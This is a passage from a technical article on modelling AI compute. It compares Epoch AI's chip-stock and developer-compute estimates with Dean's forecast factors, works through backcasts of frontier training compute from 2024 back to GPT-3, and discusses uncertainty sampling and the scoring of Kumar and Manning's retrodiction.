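For chips, the main public source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a series of quarterly estimates for the large designers. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip types using remarks in earnings reports, then divides each part by an estimated price. The results can be checked against one statement by Nvidia's chief executive, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 3 million of the later Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its error on Nvidia's total is evidently modest. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's chips. Most of its 90% intervals for individual estimates span a factor of about two.

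The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates Epoch AI's first release to 8 January 2026. That release put the cumulative total above 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch AI estimated that designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. These figures count chips on delivery and do not subtract retired ones. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. A backcast should use operating chips, because chips that have not been installed cannot train models.

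Several easily confused growth rates describe this supply. The stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) and roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly 6-fold growth in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived in volume. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Second-hand accounts confuse the two quantities. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of Epoch AI's fit, applies 3.3 to computing capacity in one line and to production capacity in another. A modeller who used 2.5 as the growth of the stock in 2023 would miss the steepest rise in the series.

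The series also starts late, covering Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and the other designers only from 2024. Adding up all the rows would make the first appearance of Google's chips look like growth. Nvidia accounts for about 13 million of the 20 million H100e, so comparing a total for Nvidia alone in 2022 with a total for everyone in 2025 could overstate growth by a factor of up to 1.5, or 15% a year. Epoch AI justifies the late start on the grounds that the last two years of sales make up most of the current stock, which is true in 2025 but doesn't help estimate the stock in 2021. For 2020 and 2021, a modeller has to extend the method backwards using Nvidia's older accounts and the prices of its older chips.

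Dean's figures and Epoch AI's differ widely in the early years. For the end of 2024, Dean's figure of 8.5 million H100e is close, given the uncertainty, to the 6.7 million or so implied by a tripling to 20 million in 2025. But extending Epoch AI's trend of 3.3-fold growth a year backwards gives 1.8 million for the end of 2023, compared with Dean's 4 million, and 0.6 million for the end of 2022, compared with Dean's 2 million. Even the slowest growth in Epoch AI's interval gives only 1 million for the end of 2022.

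Nvidia's revenue suggests that Dean's early figure is too high. The company earned $11.3 billion from AI computing hardware between about February 2022 and January 2023. Epoch AI puts the price of an A100, the main AI chip of that year, at $10,000 to $15,000, so Nvidia could have sold at most about 1.1 million of them. An A100 has roughly a third of the H100's peak performance, which makes the total around 0.3 million H100e. To reach Dean's 2 million, another 1.7 million would have to come from other designers and from sales before 2022. Some of that certainly existed, but 1.7 million seems like a lot. With the same allocation shares, a backcast using Dean's stock puts the largest training run at the end of 2022 at about 3.6 times the size given by a backcast using Epoch AI's trend.

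### Developers' compute

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported the electrical power of the data centres it used, and Epoch AI converts the power to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at about 0.1, 0.4 and 1.7 million H100e for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) refined these estimates in September. The table adds a second estimate for OpenAI, based on its cloud spending, and figures for two rivals, all from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Brackets contain 90% intervals.

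| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported power | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| OpenAI, H100e from power | 103,000 | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| OpenAI, H100e from spending | – | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Google DeepMind, H100e | – | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
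| Anthropic, H100e | – | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |

The two methods agree on the amount of compute OpenAI had in 2025 but give different growth rates. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold that year by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method, and the lower rate is hardly faster than that of the world stock. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions. That method is weakest in the earliest year, because OpenAI appears to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW. The 0.2 GW for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so power may have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024. The figures probably also exclude the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25%.

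Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which developer had the most compute, because Google DeepMind's intervals overlap OpenAI's in both years. Epoch AI labels the 2024 values for DeepMind and Anthropic as backcasts. For DeepMind, it applied its estimate of the lab's 2025 share of Google's compute to 2024 with a wider interval, and calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess". Testing a backcasting model against these values therefore compares one backcast with another.

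A developer's share also depends on which chip stock it is measured against. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 were 8.5% of the 20 million sold, 11% of the operating stock if that was 16 million, and 14% if it was 12 million. Any of these shares works if the modeller multiplies it by the stock used to calculate it. Multiplying 14% by the 20 million sold would give OpenAI 2.8 million H100e, about two-thirds more than it had.

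The choice of chip stock even affects whether OpenAI's share appears to have grown in the past. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about 5.6% of all chips sold by the end of 2023 and 5.8% a year later. Dividing the same OpenAI estimates by Dean's stock gives 2.6% and 4.5%, a rise of about three-quarters. Dean's forecast has the leading company's share growing 1.5-fold a year, so a backcast over 2024 can support or contradict that rate depending on which stock it uses. In 2025, OpenAI's share of chips sold rose to nearly 9% on Epoch AI's figures, which does fit Dean's rate.

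### Comparing one run with a year's compute

The easiest mistake in joining the two records is to compare a single training run with a whole year's computing. By Epoch AI's trend, the world stock of chips averaged about 1.2 million H100e in 2023. Running all year at 30% of their peak, those chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. Gemini Ultra used less than half a percent of that. All the models in Kumar and Manning's data for 2023 together used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, or a little over 1%.

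Kumar and Manning assign 40% of AI compute to training released models in 2025, following Dean. Applied to the world's chips in 2023, the same fraction would give a training total more than 30 times the recorded one. Much of the difference is chip capacity that the database does not cover, because companies also use AI chips to serve models to customers and to recommend videos and advertisements, and some chips stand idle. Epoch AI estimates that even most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than final training runs. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's projection for 2026, all training runs together would need about 1 GW, whereas AI data centres worldwide already had about 11 GW in 2024. A backcast that starts from chips therefore needs a much smaller fraction than 40% for released models.

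Frontier training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer. It has grown about 5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing 5 by 1.4 gives 3.6, so the computing power in use at any one time during the largest run grew only slightly faster than the world's chip stock, which grew about 3.3-fold a year. The largest run's share of a year's compute rose by about half every year, mainly because the run occupied its chips for more of the year. A backcast that keeps the length of runs fixed could reproduce that growth only by giving the leading developer more chips than it had.

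## Running a model backwards from 2024 to 2020, step by step

The simplest backcast divides the compute of the largest training run of 2024 by a growth factor once for each year back to 2020. The growth factors here come from Dean's forecast: 2.25 a year for the world stock of AI chips and 1.5 a year for the leading developer's share of it. This backcast is a worked example that Dean did not publish. His factors are for 2025 to 2027, so a poor match would not be evidence against his forecast.

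The target is GPT-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Rounding to one digit could make that figure wrong by up to a fifth, which is small compared with the errors below.

The first anchor is GPT-4o, the largest 2024 release in Kumar and Manning's data, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It came out in May 2024, four years after GPT-3, so the growth factor applies four times.

### From GPT-4o back to GPT-3

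Suppose that the leading developer's share of world compute stayed the same from 2020 to 2024, and that the fractions going to training and to the largest run did too. Then only the chip stock changes:

2.25^4 ≈ 25.6

3.8 × 10^25 / 25.6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about five times the training compute of GPT-3.

A backcast value that is too high means that the model's growth is too slow, although an overestimate can look like a sign of too much growth. The calculation divides the 2024 value by the model's growth factor, so a factor that is too small gives too high a value for 2020. Multiplying GPT-3's training compute by the same factor gives 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for 2024, which is a fifth of GPT-4o's training compute and too low by the same factor that the backcast is too high.

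Now let the developer share grow 1.5-fold a year as well. The two factors together give growth of about 3.4-fold a year:

3.4^4 ≈ 134

3.8 × 10^25 / 134 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The result is within about 5% of GPT-3's training compute. With the slower 1.4-fold share growth that Dean uses elsewhere, the result would be 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 30% too high.

The supply factor has some independent support for these years. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, almost the same as Dean's 2.25. Training compute grew 3.36-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, so the other factors in the model must together have grown about 1.46-fold a year, close to Dean's 1.5. But the calculation includes no evidence about OpenAI's share in 2020. If the share was about 4% in 2024, growth of 1.5-fold a year puts it at 0.8% in 2020. Training compute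 would have grown just as fast if the share had stayed at 4% and the largest run had taken up a growing fraction of OpenAI's compute.

### Changing the anchor

The largest training run of 2024 was probably not GPT-4o's but the OpenAI run that Dean estimates at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Starting from this run and using the same growth of 3.4-fold a year gives

3 × 10^26 / 134 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

which is more than seven times the training compute of GPT-3.

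The table adds Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as anchors. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle columns show the backcast value for 2020 as a multiple of GPT-3's training compute, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Years back to GPT-3 | Result with growth of 2.25 | Result with growth of 3.4 | Growth needed for a match |
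|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 | 4.9 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI's estimated run of 2024 | 3 × 10^26 | 4 | 39 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5.1 | 27 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The assumed 3.4-fold growth matches the past almost perfectly if the model starts from GPT-4o, but is far too slow if it starts from OpenAI's estimated run, which implies 5.6-fold growth. Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 also suggest that 3.4 is too low, though by less. GPT-4o is the only one of the four anchors that supports 3.4, and it came from a year in which the largest recorded release was slightly smaller than the previous year's.

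The right anchor depends on the target. GPT-4o is the counterpart to GPT-3 if the target is the largest released model of each year, since both come from the same database. OpenAI's estimated run is less certain, but it is the better choice for backcasting the largest run by any developer. It also fits Dean's other inputs for 2024, in which the largest run takes about an eighth of OpenAI's compute. GPT-4o would take only 1.5% of that compute, and backcasting from it means assuming that this lower fraction also held in 2020.

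The poor match from OpenAI's estimated run also calls for caution. The estimate of the run's size is based partly on OpenAI's past scaling trend, which was faster than 3.4-fold a year, so dividing it by 3.4 for each year back to 2020 gives too high a value. If the run finished near the end of 2024, about four and a half years after GPT-3, the extra half-year lowers the backcast to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still four times too high.

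Adding another input can change which anchor looks better. Both calculations hold the length of training runs constant, but runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Including this raises growth from 3.4-fold to about 4.8-fold a year, or roughly 510-fold over four years. The backcast from OpenAI's estimated run then falls to about twice GPT-3's compute, and the one from GPT-4o falls to a quarter of it. The GPT-4o backcast therefore matches GPT-3 almost exactly only if run length is held constant.

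### The years in between

The comparison so far has used only 2020, but a backcast also produces a value for each year between 2020 and 2024. Kumar and Manning count three models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2021, eight by the end of 2022, and none above 10^25 until 2023. The largest new models of 2021 and 2022 were therefore each between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The table compares these limits with three of the backcasts, using whole calendar years.

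| Year | Largest recorded release (FLOP) | From GPT-4o, growth 2.25 | From GPT-4o, growth 3.4 | From OpenAI's estimated run, growth 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 2022 | 10^24 to 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 2021 | 10^24 to 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^23 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
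| 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^24 |

The backcast that closely matched GPT-3 is too low by a factor of 4.5 in 2023. This is the largest error in the series, and reporting only the two end points would have hidden it. The backcast also falls just below the lower limit in 2021. No constant growth factor above 1 can fit both Gemini Ultra and GPT-4o, because recorded compute fell between them.

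The backcast from OpenAI's estimated run is less than twice Gemini Ultra's training compute in 2023, but it exceeds the 2022 record by a factor of at least 2.6 and the 2020 record by 7.5. A steadily growing gap like this suggests a wrong growth rate, because a wrong anchor alone would put every year off by the same factor. Both errors can occur together, and they are hard to separate with only a few irregular data points.

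### A conditional check on 2023 to 2025

A modeller can test the share factor by itself for 2023 to 2025, because separate estimates exist for the world's chips and for OpenAI's. In this conditional backcast, the modeller replaces Dean's figure of 2.25 for growth in the chip stock with the estimated growth, then checks whether Dean's share growth of 1.5 reproduces OpenAI's compute.

Based on Epoch AI's estimates from reported power, OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold over these two years, or 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock of compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it grew at that average rate across 2024 and 2025, and roughly tripled in 2025, it must have grown about 3.6-fold in 2024.

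OpenAI's share of the stock grew 1.4- to 1.5-fold in 2025, depending on rounding, and hardly at all in 2024. These figures are OpenAI's growth divided by the stock's growth.

The table starts from 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, the best-measured year, and works backwards.

| Assumption | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2023 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from OpenAI's reported power | 386,000 | 103,000 |
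| Stock grows 2.25-fold and share 1.5-fold | 513,000 | 151,000 |
| Estimated stock growth, constant share | 581,000 | 160,000 |
| Estimated stock growth, share grows 1.5-fold | 387,000 | 71,000 |
| Estimated stock growth, share grows 1.25-fold | 465,000 | 102,000 |

With estimated supply, 1.5-fold share growth reproduces compute at the end of 2024 almost exactly but gives too little at the end of 2023. Rounding in OpenAI's power figure does not quite explain the shortfall, because even the lowest power that rounds to the reported 0.2 GW would correspond to about 77,000 H100e. The last row matches 2023 only because 1.25 is the rate that reproduces the two-year growth, so the match is not evidence for the model.

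Replacing the supply factor shows that the combined factor of 3.4 concealed two partly offsetting errors. Over these two years, Dean's supply growth was too slow, and his share growth was about right for 2025 but too fast for 2024. Together, his two factors still overstate OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 by nearly half.

This test covers the company's total compute but not how much went into its largest run. If the fraction of compute used for training and the largest run's share of training compute were constant, the run would grow at the same rate as the company's compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's growth of about 4-fold a year roughly matches the 4 to 5-fold annual growth in the training compute of frontier language models. That makes constant fractions plausible but does not confirm them for OpenAI, which released no model as large as Dean's estimated run in 2024.

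### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

A single backcast value gives no indication of how wrong it might be. To find out, the modeller replaces each uncertain input with a probability distribution and runs the backcast many times:

1. Choose a distribution for each input, such as the growth of the chip stock.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
3. Run the backcast with those values and store the result for every year.
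4. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
5. For each year, report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the stored results.

The 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval. Kumar and Manning use this method with 1,000 runs. They draw the allocation gradient uniformly from its range, and do the same for the largest-model share in past years. For future growth in AI compute, they add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their central rate of 4.1-fold a year.

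A lognormal distribution is convenient for a growth rate because it cannot go below zero and its uncertainty is a factor in either direction. If the 90% interval for each of Dean's growth rates extends by a factor of 1.2 on either side, the stock grows 1.9- to 2.7-fold a year and the share 1.25- to 1.8-fold. These uncertainties compound over four years. If the two errors are independent, the 90% interval for the 2020 backcast from GPT-4o extends by a factor of 2.8 on either side, which gives an eightfold range from 1.0 × 10^23 to 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

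Error in the anchor shifts the estimate for every year by the same factor instead of compounding. If the estimate of GPT-4o's training compute could also be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the interval widens to between 6 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its upper end is close to the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP that the constant-share backcast produced.

The compute used to train GPT-4o and the compute of OpenAI's estimated run are different quantities, so a modeller should not cover both with one wide distribution. Its median would be around 10^26 FLOP, which is not an estimate of either. Running the sampling once for each anchor and reporting two intervals is clearer.

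The modeller must also choose whether to draw one growth rate for the whole period or a new one each year. With a central rate of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, one draw per run gives a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 2.2 on either side after four years. With independent yearly draws, the factor is only about 1.5 because high and low years partly cancel. A single draw is appropriate when the average rate is uncertain, and yearly draws when the rate fluctuates around a known average.

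### Drawing correlated parameters together

The calculation above assumed that errors in the stock and the share are independent, but they are often correlated. Two parameters are positively correlated if high values of one tend to come with high values of the other, and negatively correlated if they tend to come with low values.

When a company's share is calculated from a known amount of compute, it is negatively correlated with the estimate of the world stock. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 2.6% of Dean's world stock of 4 million H100e, or 5.6% of the 1.8 million implied by Epoch AI's trend. A program that draws the stock and share separately will sometimes combine 4 million with 5.6%, which gives OpenAI 224,000 H100e, or 1.8 million with 2.6%, which gives it 47,000. The data support neither value, and both make the interval too wide.

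Real events can produce the opposite correlation. Dean expects demand from AI developers to drive the growth in chip production. If so, unusually heavy fundraising by developers could speed up both the growth in the chip stock and the rise in the leading company's share. Drawing the two rates independently would then make the interval too narrow, because it would too rarely combine two high rates or two low ones.

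To draw two growth rates together, a modeller can take two independent values, z1 and z2, from a standard normal distribution and set

ln(stock growth) = ln 2.25 + 0.111 × z1

ln(share growth) = ln 1.5 + 0.111 × (r × z1 + √(1 − r²) × z2)

where r is the correlation between the logarithms of the two rates. The number 0.111 is ln 1.2 / 1.645, which produces the 90% intervals used above. Because z1 appears in both lines, a high draw for the stock also shifts the share, upwards if r is positive and downwards if it is negative. The next table shows the effect on the backcast from GPT-4o, without any error in the anchor.

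| Correlation (r) | Factor on either side | 90% interval for 2020 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 × 10^23 to 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.0 × 10^23 to 8.0 × 10^23 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 × 10^23 to 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0.7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 |

The median is the same in every row, so a modeller who looks only at the central estimate will not notice the problem.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024, which it labels a backcast, is a published example of correlated sampling. It starts from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI fits a growth curve through the two totals to obtain a spending rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. It then divides that rate by a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval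 of 145,000 to 298,000.

Epoch AI allows each spending figure to be wrong by about 20% and assumes the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. This is sensible because both figures came from the same outlet, which may have defined "compute spending" the same way for both years. If that definition was too broad, both figures are too high, but the growth between them is less affected. With independent errors, the 90% interval for spending growth would be about 2.1- to 3.5-fold, instead of 2.3- to 3.3-fold.

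The right correlation between two inputs is not always clear. For Google, Epoch AI samples the stock of Nvidia chips independently of the stock of Google's own chips, and calls this a simplification. An error in the estimate of Google's total would push both figures in the same direction, but Google may buy fewer Nvidia chips when it makes more of its own. When the sign of a correlation is uncertain, the modeller can run the backcast with a positive and a negative value and report both intervals.

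Sometimes the modeller can avoid choosing a correlation by calculating one parameter from the others. Kumar and Manning do this for 2024 by setting the largest-model share so that the largest run equals GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In a simulation with a higher compute total, the share is therefore lower. For OpenAI after 2023, the modeller can sample the company's compute directly, without using the world stock or the share.

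## Scoring the match between model and record

A backcast can match the record in one respect and miss it badly in another. The backcast from GPT-4o, for example, nearly matched GPT-3 but fell far short of Gemini Ultra. A full report therefore gives the error in level, the error in growth rate, the coverage and width of the prediction intervals, and the gain over a simple baseline.

### Errors in level and growth

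The error in level is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the model's value to the recorded value, so its unit is the order of magnitude (OOM). An error of +0.3 means the model's value is about twice the recorded one, and −0.3 means it is about half.

If errors are not measured in logarithms, the latest years dominate the result. The backcast from OpenAI's estimated run of 2024 was too high by 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and by 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2020. The first error is twenty times the second in FLOP, even though the backcast was less than twice the recorded value in 2023 and more than seven times the recorded value in 2020.

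Epidemiologists have the same problem with case counts, which also grow exponentially. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that plain differences also penalise underestimates of growth less than overestimates. Suppose compute grew 4.5-fold a year for four years, or 410-fold in total. A forecast with an annual growth factor that is too low by a factor of 1.25 predicts 168-fold growth and misses by 242. A forecast with one that is too high by the same factor predicts 1,001-fold growth and misses by 591. In logarithms, both forecasts are off by 0.39 OOM.

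Plain differences are still useful for some purposes. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, argue that a score should penalize forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Similarly, for a regulator planning its staff, overlooking 100 AI models is a bigger problem than overlooking one. For model counts, it makes sense to report both plain differences and relative errors.

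Several of the recorded counts are zero, which has no logarithm. Bosse and colleagues use a common remedy, adding 1 to every forecast and observation before taking logarithms. This hardly changes large counts but shrinks the errors in small ones. For example, a forecast of 1 model when the record has 2 is then off by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.

The level errors also contain the growth error. If growth is roughly constant in both the model and the record, then

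level error = anchor error + years from the anchor × yearly growth error

The backcast from OpenAI's estimated run was 0.87 OOM too high after four years, or 0.22 OOM a year if the anchor is right. The same growth error adds to the level error each year, so four steadily rising level errors are evidence of one mistake rather than four.

### A score for intervals

Coverage is the fraction of recorded values that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. A modeller can reach full coverage by making the intervals uselessly wide, so the score must also account for width. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) follows the principle "maximize sharpness subject to calibration", meaning that intervals should be as narrow as possible while still containing the outcomes at their stated rate.

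The interval score combines width and coverage in one number. For a 90% interval from l to u,

score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance from the recorded value to the nearer bound, if the value lies outside)

Lower scores are better. The factor of 20 is 2/α, where α is the probability the forecaster assigns to values outside the interval, here 0.1. For a 50% interval the factor would be 4, because a miss is less surprising.

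This is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting an interval they do not believe in. If they narrow a 90% interval to look more precise, the expected penalties increase by more than the width decreases, and if they widen it to be safe, the width increases by more than the expected penalties decrease.

The rule stays proper on a logarithmic scale if the modeller takes the logarithms of l, u and the recorded value before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes the rule improper. In a simulated example from Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models then scored best.

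As an example, the table scores two versions of the backcast from GPT-4o against GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra, with widths and penalties in OOMs. The narrow version includes only the uncertainty in the two growth rates. The wide version also allows the figure for GPT-4o's training compute to be wrong by a factor of 3.

| Year | Recorded (FLOP) | Version | 90% interval (FLOP) | Width | Penalty | Score |
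|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Narrow | 1.0 × 10^23 to 8.0 × 10^23 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Wide | 6 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Narrow | 8.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | 0.22 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | Wide | 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 | 0.98 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Both intervals contain GPT-3, so the narrow one scores better in 2020. Both miss Gemini Ultra, the narrow one by 0.54 OOM and the wide one by 0.16. The two versions tie on coverage, at one out of two, but the wide version has the better average score, 2.8 against 5.9. The ranking by average depends on a single bad miss, which is a good reason to publish the yearly scores along with the mean.

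### Gain over a simple baseline

Almost any model with steady exponential growth will roughly follow a record that grew exponentially. To find out whether the details of a compute-allocation model add anything, the modeller scores a simple trend in the same way and divides the model's mean score by the trend's. A ratio below 1 means that the model did better than the trend. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, a study of COVID-19 hospital forecasts for England, uses this kind of ratio to compare pairs of models.

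The next table compares Dean's growth factors with a trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, the middle of the range Kumar and Manning cite. It uses the size of the level error instead of the interval score because this comparison doesn't require forecast intervals.

| Anchor | Yearly growth | Error in 2020 (OOM) | Error in 2023 (OOM) | Mean size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4 (Dean's factors) | −0.02 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
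| GPT-4o | 4.5 (trend) | −0.51 | −0.77 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI's estimated run | 3.4 (Dean's factors) | +0.87 | +0.25 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI's estimated run | 4.5 (trend) | +0.39 | +0.12 | 0.26 |

The errors with Dean's factors are 0.53 times as large as the trend's when GPT-4o is the anchor, and 2.2 times as large when OpenAI's estimated run is. The anchor matters more than the choice between model and trend, so a modeller who claims a gain over the baseline should show that it holds for both anchors.

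The 4.5-fold trend partly reflects growth in the test years, which could favour the baseline. The 6.9-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for the top ten models up to June 2020 avoids most of this overlap. With this figure, the trend has a mean error of 1.1 OOM from GPT-4o and 0.21 from OpenAI's run, so the conclusion is the same.

### Kumar and Manning's retrodiction

The most complete published comparison is Kumar and Manning's retrodiction of model counts for 2020 to 2023, years they also used to fit their model. For each of three fixed compute thresholds, they count all models above it released by the end of each year. They also count the models released in each year whose training compute was within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 OOMs of the largest model to date. Each cell below gives the recorded number, with the retrodicted median and 90% interval in brackets.

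| Models counted | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | 2 (1; 0–4) | 9 (13; 8–27) | 29 (29; 19–60) | 54 (54; 36–128) |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | 0 (0; 0–0) | 3 (2; 0–3) | 8 (8; 3–10) | 19 (22; 13–44) |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 0 (0; 0–0) | 0 (0; 0–0) | 0 (0; 0–0) | 4 (4; 0–5) |
| Within 0.5 OOM of the frontier | 3 (6; 1–12) | 4 (4; 1–19) | 5 (5; 1–12) | 5 (4; 2–18) |
| Within 1 OOM | 7 (12; 5–24) | 19 (9; 5–34) | 16 (9; 4–28) | 11 (9; 5–35) |
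| Within 1.5 OOMs | 11 (18; 8–39) | 27 (15; 8–51) | 22 (15; 7–44) | 17 (14; 9–50) |

All 24 recorded values lie inside their intervals, counting values on the boundary as inside. Kumar and Manning call this "considerable evidence" that their forecast intervals will contain the actual numbers of models in the coming years. The medians are also fairly close to the recorded values. The worst is the median of 9 models within one OOM of the frontier in 2021, compared with 19 in the record.

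They also caution that some recorded values are closer to the 5th or 95th percentile than to the median. By absolute difference, this is true of five cells: the counts above 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP for 2021, and all three frontier counts for 2020. The count of 3 models above 10^24 FLOP for 2021 equals the upper bound, so one more model would have been a miss.

Four of the 12 cells for fixed thresholds contain a recorded zero and an interval from zero to zero. In at least two of these, a match was almost guaranteed. GPT-3's 46% share implies a recorded total of about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for 2020. If the retrodiction starts from that total, as seems likely, no simulated model could pass 10^24 FLOP that year. The same cells would be a meaningful test of a model that has to derive the total from chip supply. For example, the backcast from OpenAI's estimated run gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 2022, which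 wrongly put at least one model above 10^25.

Three more cells have a lower bound of zero. A count cannot be negative, so these intervals can miss only if the recorded count is above the upper bound. Their true coverage should be at least 95% even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

### How many separate tests there are

The cells share many of the same AI models, because any model above 10^25 FLOP is also above 10^24 and 10^23, and a model released in 2021 also appears in the fixed-threshold counts for 2022 and 2023.

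Cumulative counts can also hide errors that cancel. At the end of 2022, the allocation model's median count of AI models above 10^23 FLOP and the recorded count are both 29. But at the end of 2021 the median was 13 and the recorded count was 9, so the median was four too high. It then rose by 16 during 2022, while the recorded count rose by 20, so the allocation model added about four too few. (The difference between two medians is only roughly the median number of new models.) Scoring each year's new models separately would show both errors.

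The frontier counts are nested, though not cumulative, and their errors tend to be in the same direction. All three medians are too high in 2020, and none is too high from 2021 to 2023. The largest-model share probably explains much of this. The recorded shares for 2020, 2022 and 2023 imply about 6, 19 and 8 models within one order of magnitude of the largest, and the record has 7, 16 and 11. The allocation equation is therefore correct to within a factor of 1.5 given the recorded share, and most of the median error for 2020 and 2022 comes from sampling that share at random.

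This comparison is more informative than the intervals because it could easily have failed. The full range of the LMS gives an interval of about 6 to 57 such models, so only an unusual recorded count would fall outside it.

### Very wide intervals and a weak gain

For 2021, the interval for the number of models within half an order of magnitude of the frontier runs from 1 to 19, and the recorded number is 4. On average, the upper bound of the 12 frontier intervals is about eight times the lower bound. When every value lies inside its interval, the interval score equals the width, so narrower intervals would have scored better. On a log scale, all the bounds could move a third of the way towards the median and still cover all 12 values.

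For the frontier counts, Kumar and Manning's medians are only slightly more accurate than a baseline that predicts each year will have the same number of models as the year before. For 2021 to 2023, the mean error across the nine cells is 0.14 OOM for the medians and 0.16 for the baseline. For models within one OOM of the frontier, the two errors are practically equal.

Their model predicts the cumulative count of models above 10^23 FLOP better than repeating the previous year's growth factor does. Its medians exactly match the recorded counts of 29 for 2022 and 54 for 2023, while repeating the growth factor gives about 41 and 93. Above 10^24 FLOP, repeating the growth factor gives 21 for 2023, slightly closer to the recorded 19 than the model's median of 22.

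The retrodiction also does not test the LMS distribution that the main forecast uses. For past years, Kumar and Manning use a uniform distribution with a median of about 28%. For 2025 to 2028, they use a lognormal distribution with a median near 16%, because they expect more developers to train models at the largest scale. The median number of models within one OOM of the frontier is therefore higher in the forecast (14 to 16) than in the retrodiction (9 to 12). Using the uniform distribution in the forecast lowers the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 from 165 to 137.

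### The arithmetic of full coverage

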